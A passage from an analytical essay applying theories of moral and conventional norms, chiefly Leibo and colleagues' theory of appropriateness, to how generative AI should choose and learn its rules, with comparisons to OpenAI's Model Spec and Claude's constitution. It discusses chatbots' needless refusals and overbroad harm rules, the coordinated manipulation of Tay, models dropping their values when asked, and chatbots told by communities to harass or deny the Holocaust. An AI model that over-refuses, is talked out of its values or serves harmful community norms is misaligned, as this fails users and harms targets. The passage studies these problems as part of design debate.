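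A finding about where a belief comes from can also weaken a person's grounds for trusting it. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees in every room, it may be right about this one, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature. Similarly, if a man would have approved of whatever his neighbours approved of, his confidence that they are right is no evidence that they are. Claim 1, that people learn norms from one another and sustain them by approval and disapproval, makes this a reasonable worry about many norms. The worry is weaker for the norm against cruelty if Turiel is right that children respond to the victim's pain, because their judgment then depends on something besides their neighbours' opinions. But responding to pain makes their judgment more trustworthy only if pain is relevant to whether an act is wrong, and no experiment can show that it is.

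Research can also show whether a norm serves a particular goal. Leibo and colleagues (2024) give the example of forecasters who expect one another to express beliefs as probabilities and revise them as new evidence arrives. These habits make predictions more accurate, which justifies the norm to anyone who wants accuracy. Similarly, evidence about the effects of hitting can justify a rule against it to anyone who wants fewer children to get hurt, but not to a bully who doesn't care. Someone who accepts claim 4 will say that the bully merely lacks a goal that the rest of the community shares and enforces. An opponent will say that the child's pain gives the bully a reason to stop, whether or not he or anyone else cares about it.

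## What the theory recommends for generative AI

A chatbot talks to people who disagree about values, and somebody has to choose which standards it follows. Developers can't put off that choice until philosophers decide whether the bully has a reason to stop. Leibo and colleagues address this problem in the last part of their 2024 paper.

The alignment problem, as AI researchers usually call it, is how to get AI systems to do what people want. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent system should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues don't expect people to agree on a single set of values even then. They think societies hold together because laws, courts and customs keep disagreements from escalating, and that AI systems should fit into these arrangements.

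### One model behind two apps

Suppose a phone has two apps, "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant", that use the same language model. The model could do either job, but the choice of app still matters because the user signals by it which norms they have accepted. If someone asks for help with a printer, a rude joke would be inappropriate from the tech-support app, but a user who had opened the comedy app would have little reason to complain.

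Chatbots often lack this kind of information. They have only what the user types, and can't tell who she is, why she is asking or who else is in the room. Leibo and colleagues think this is why so many chatbots sound like corporate helplines. Bland answers rarely offend anyone, but they come with needless refusals, which can be just as inappropriate as rudeness. Automated filters have a similar problem. They often rate drag queens' posts as toxic because of insults that are playful within that community.

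A system could learn more about the context by collecting users' age, race and location, but this would threaten their privacy and could lead it to discriminate. Separate apps reduce the need for this data because people sort themselves by context when they choose one.

### Spreading the last stage of training

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to behave in particular ways, often by hiring people to rate its answers. Leibo and colleagues compare these raters to jurors rather than voters, since the developer can tell them to apply its rules instead of their own preferences.

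The theory of appropriateness recommends that many more groups help set the norms that generative AI follows. A company would supply a general model, and app developers and online communities would adapt their own copies. A comedy app for a religiously conservative country would then follow different norms from one for a secular country. Groups could add explicit norms by writing instructions for the model to read before each conversation, or implicit norms by training its weights.

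The supplier would remain responsible for "fundamental safety, ethical, and legal safeguards", and the other groups for secondary matters. So the plan needs a way to decide which norms are fundamental. A domain theorist would choose rules against harm and injustice. A conventionalist could choose the norms that the widest range of people insist on. The two lists might look much the same at first, but if a new way to hurt people were discovered, the domain theorist would add a rule against it right away, while the conventionalist would add one only after enough people objected.

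Communities may also neglect their AI systems. Everyone in a forum benefits from a well-trained chatbot, but each member would rather let someone else correct it, just as people would rather let others punish cheats. Leibo and colleagues suggest that members who do this work may earn the others' trust, and that dissatisfied users can move to another community. They concede that moving may be too hard for people with close ties to other members.

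### Learning from approval and disapproval

In this plan, users teach a system by sanctioning it, or by sanctioning one another where it can observe them. A "dislike" button would work but miss a lot, so Leibo and colleagues would rather have the system recognise the sanctions people already use. It would analyse the emotional tone of users' replies, notice when they abandon a conversation, and study what has led moderators to ban people.

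Users can abuse such a system. In 2016, a group of them coordinated to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to say offensive things, and Tay had no way to judge whether they were trustworthy. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whether a user is a reliable guide to the community's norms. They also suggest that a system could learn a new norm at once but not act on it until it passed safety tests.

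In Nucci and Turiel's preschool observations, adults reacted about as intensely to moral offences as to conventional ones, but said different things about them. A system that reduces each reaction to a score for approval or disapproval would lose this difference. It might learn that forum members object as strongly to off-topic posts as to threats, without learning that a moderator could reasonably decide to allow off-topic posts. Developers could avoid this by also training the system on what people say when they complain.

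Machines can also sanction people. An artificial teacher might reprimand a disruptive pupil, and chatbots already sanction people more mildly when they refuse a request or point out that a remark is hurtful. Leibo and colleagues think this is especially important for companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend. They retell the story of a man who swapped racist memes with a friend, at first as a joke, but within six months came to believe them and allegedly committed an act of violence. A chatbot that returned such jokes could have the same effect, so they think it should represent wider society's norms and object gently.

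The obvious worry is who decides what a machine should object to. A government could order every chatbot to scold impolite citizens. Leibo and colleagues find this dystopian, but acknowledge that their own society has strong implicit norms against government overreach and that other societies might see it differently.

### One request in two designs

Suppose the members of an online forum enjoy tormenting strangers and have told their chatbot to help. One of them asks it to write messages that will convince a schoolgirl that all her friends despise her.

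In the first design, all norms are of one kind, and a wider group's norms take priority over a narrower group's. The forum approves of the messages, but the company that supplies the model forbids harassment, so the chatbot refuses. The limit on what the forum can customise is itself a norm of the larger group.

In the second design, the chatbot has a rule against tormenting people that doesn't depend on anybody's approval. It also refuses, and the two designs behave differently only if the wider groups change their minds.

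| Who permits the messages | All norms of one kind | Some norms independent of authority |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | Refuses, because the company forbids them | Refuses |
| The forum and the company | Refuses if the law forbids them | Refuses |
| The forum, the company and the law | Writes them | Refuses |

If the member had asked for a comedy sketch full of swearing, a system of either design would have written it once the forum and the company allowed it.

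The last row of the table may seem far-fetched, but governments have often permitted or encouraged the persecution of minorities.

The second design also has a weakness, because permission can't correct a mistake about what is harmful. A chatbot that wrongly believed violent novels hurt their readers would refuse to help any novelist with a murder scene. In Bhubaneswar, a broad rule against harm might stop a chatbot from giving a widow a recipe for fish. This is a good reason to keep such rules few and specific.

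### What two developers publish

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Some of the rules are fixed, but users or operators (businesses that build products on the models) can change others.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the 29 October 2026 version of the company's Model Spec is organised around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also has a new default of following relevant social norms. OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

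In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its current description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but it sets a few "hard constraints" on especially high-stakes behaviour because strict rules are more predictable and easier to test.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
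|---|---|---|
| Operators and users can't change | Root-level rules, such as the safety rules that apply to a request for help making a bomb | Hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack |
| Operators or users can change | User-level rules, which a user can override explicitly, and guidelines, which context can override | Some other behaviours, which operators can adjust |

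The details of OpenAI's levels come from *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who found that the hierarchy and the strictest prohibitions had not changed in October. The bioweapons example comes from Fortune (2026), and the point about operators comes from *Claude's New Constitution*, a guide for engineers by zenvanriel.

The fixed rules resemble authority-independent norms, since no customer can make it acceptable for the model to help with a bioweapon. But the distinction between fixed and adjustable rules doesn't match the one between morality and convention. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to "roast" them, and the model should generally do so despite a policy against abuse. That policy protects people from harm, but the person it protects can waive it, much as a boxer agrees to be hit. The user's consent wouldn't cover a request to insult somebody else.

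The content of some fixed rules depends on authority. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec puts more emphasis on using root-level rules to prevent violations of applicable laws, which differ between countries. Anthropic chose its hard constraints because the stakes are high, and it leaves many other moral questions to Claude's judgment.

A conventionalist can therefore read both documents as layered governance. A preschool teacher can't change a rule set by the school board, but that doesn't make it a moral rule. Similarly, OpenAI can change rules that its customers can't. In October it moved a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level, where users can override it. Anthropic's constitution also ranks the company's interests above those of operators and users in general, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany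 discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

A domain theorist could reply that a developer's power to rewrite a model's rules proves little. A child raised differently might also have learned different rules, but Turiel asks whether a child, as she was actually raised, would accept a teacher's permission to hit. The equivalent test for a model is whether, once trained, it would accept its developer's permission to help with a bioweapons attack.

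The model's reasons also matter. The constitution explains the reasoning behind the hard constraints because Anthropic wants Claude to understand it and "ideally agree". A model that refused to help make bioweapons because they kill people would be closer to the children in Turiel's studies than one that refused because a higher authority told it to. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* is sceptical and asks what it would mean for Claude to agree.

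Published rules are also poor evidence of how a model behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Leibo and colleagues observed in 2024 that people could often get a model to drop its values just by asking. Their plan makes fixed rules harder to maintain, because a community that can retrain its own copy of a model can probably train a rule out of it. If no operator is to be able to remove certain rules, the supplier has to keep some control over that training.

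### When the community approves of harm

The main objection to the plan is that a system that learns from its community will learn to do harm if the community approves of harm. Leibo and colleagues recognise the problem and discuss such norms as "pathological appropriateness". Their examples are mostly less dramatic than the forum's. They cite research that found women volunteer for thankless tasks at work more often than men, are asked more often, and agree more often. They also point out that a norm against talking about politics can keep people from discovering how many others dislike an authoritarian regime.

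Fixed rules against atrocities wouldn't help with cases like these. An AI office assistant that learned from its colleagues might keep asking women to take the minutes, and because everyone was used to the arrangement, nobody would sanction it.

A harder case is an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues leave open whether the company that supplied the model should step in. They think the answer depends on the circumstances and the law, and that interfering might itself be inappropriate for such a powerful company. They suggest involving the public in writing a policy that respects small communities but avoids crossing other people's "red lines".

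More generally, the theory recommends dividing authority among many bodies, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance. Users would adjust their own assistants, communities and app developers would set local norms, companies would set limits for the models they supply, and governments would regulate all of them. A government might require companies to ban defamation in their models' constitutions. If a forum approved of harassment, the company or the government could overrule it.

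This is a good answer when the harmful group is small and the bodies above it are better. It is less reassuring when the government is at fault, though companies and communities that don't depend on that government could still resist. Leibo and colleagues also expect that a community that tolerates harmful discrimination will struggle to attract new users. But the freedom to leave doesn't protect targets who never joined the community, such as the schoolgirl, and the people who do join the forum may like what it does.

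Dividing authority also settles who can overrule whom, but not when they should. A company deciding about the extremist network could count how many groups would object. To judge instead whether the chatbot's statements are false, or whom they hurt, it would need standards of evidence and harm, which are, according to the theory, further norms.

Domain theorists would still have to decide which rules to hold fixed. The survey of seven societies by Fessler and colleagues suggests that a short list of fixed rules against helping with acts such as rape and unprovoked battery could win wide support, whichever theory is right. Such a list would leave the company to decide how to handle Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States.
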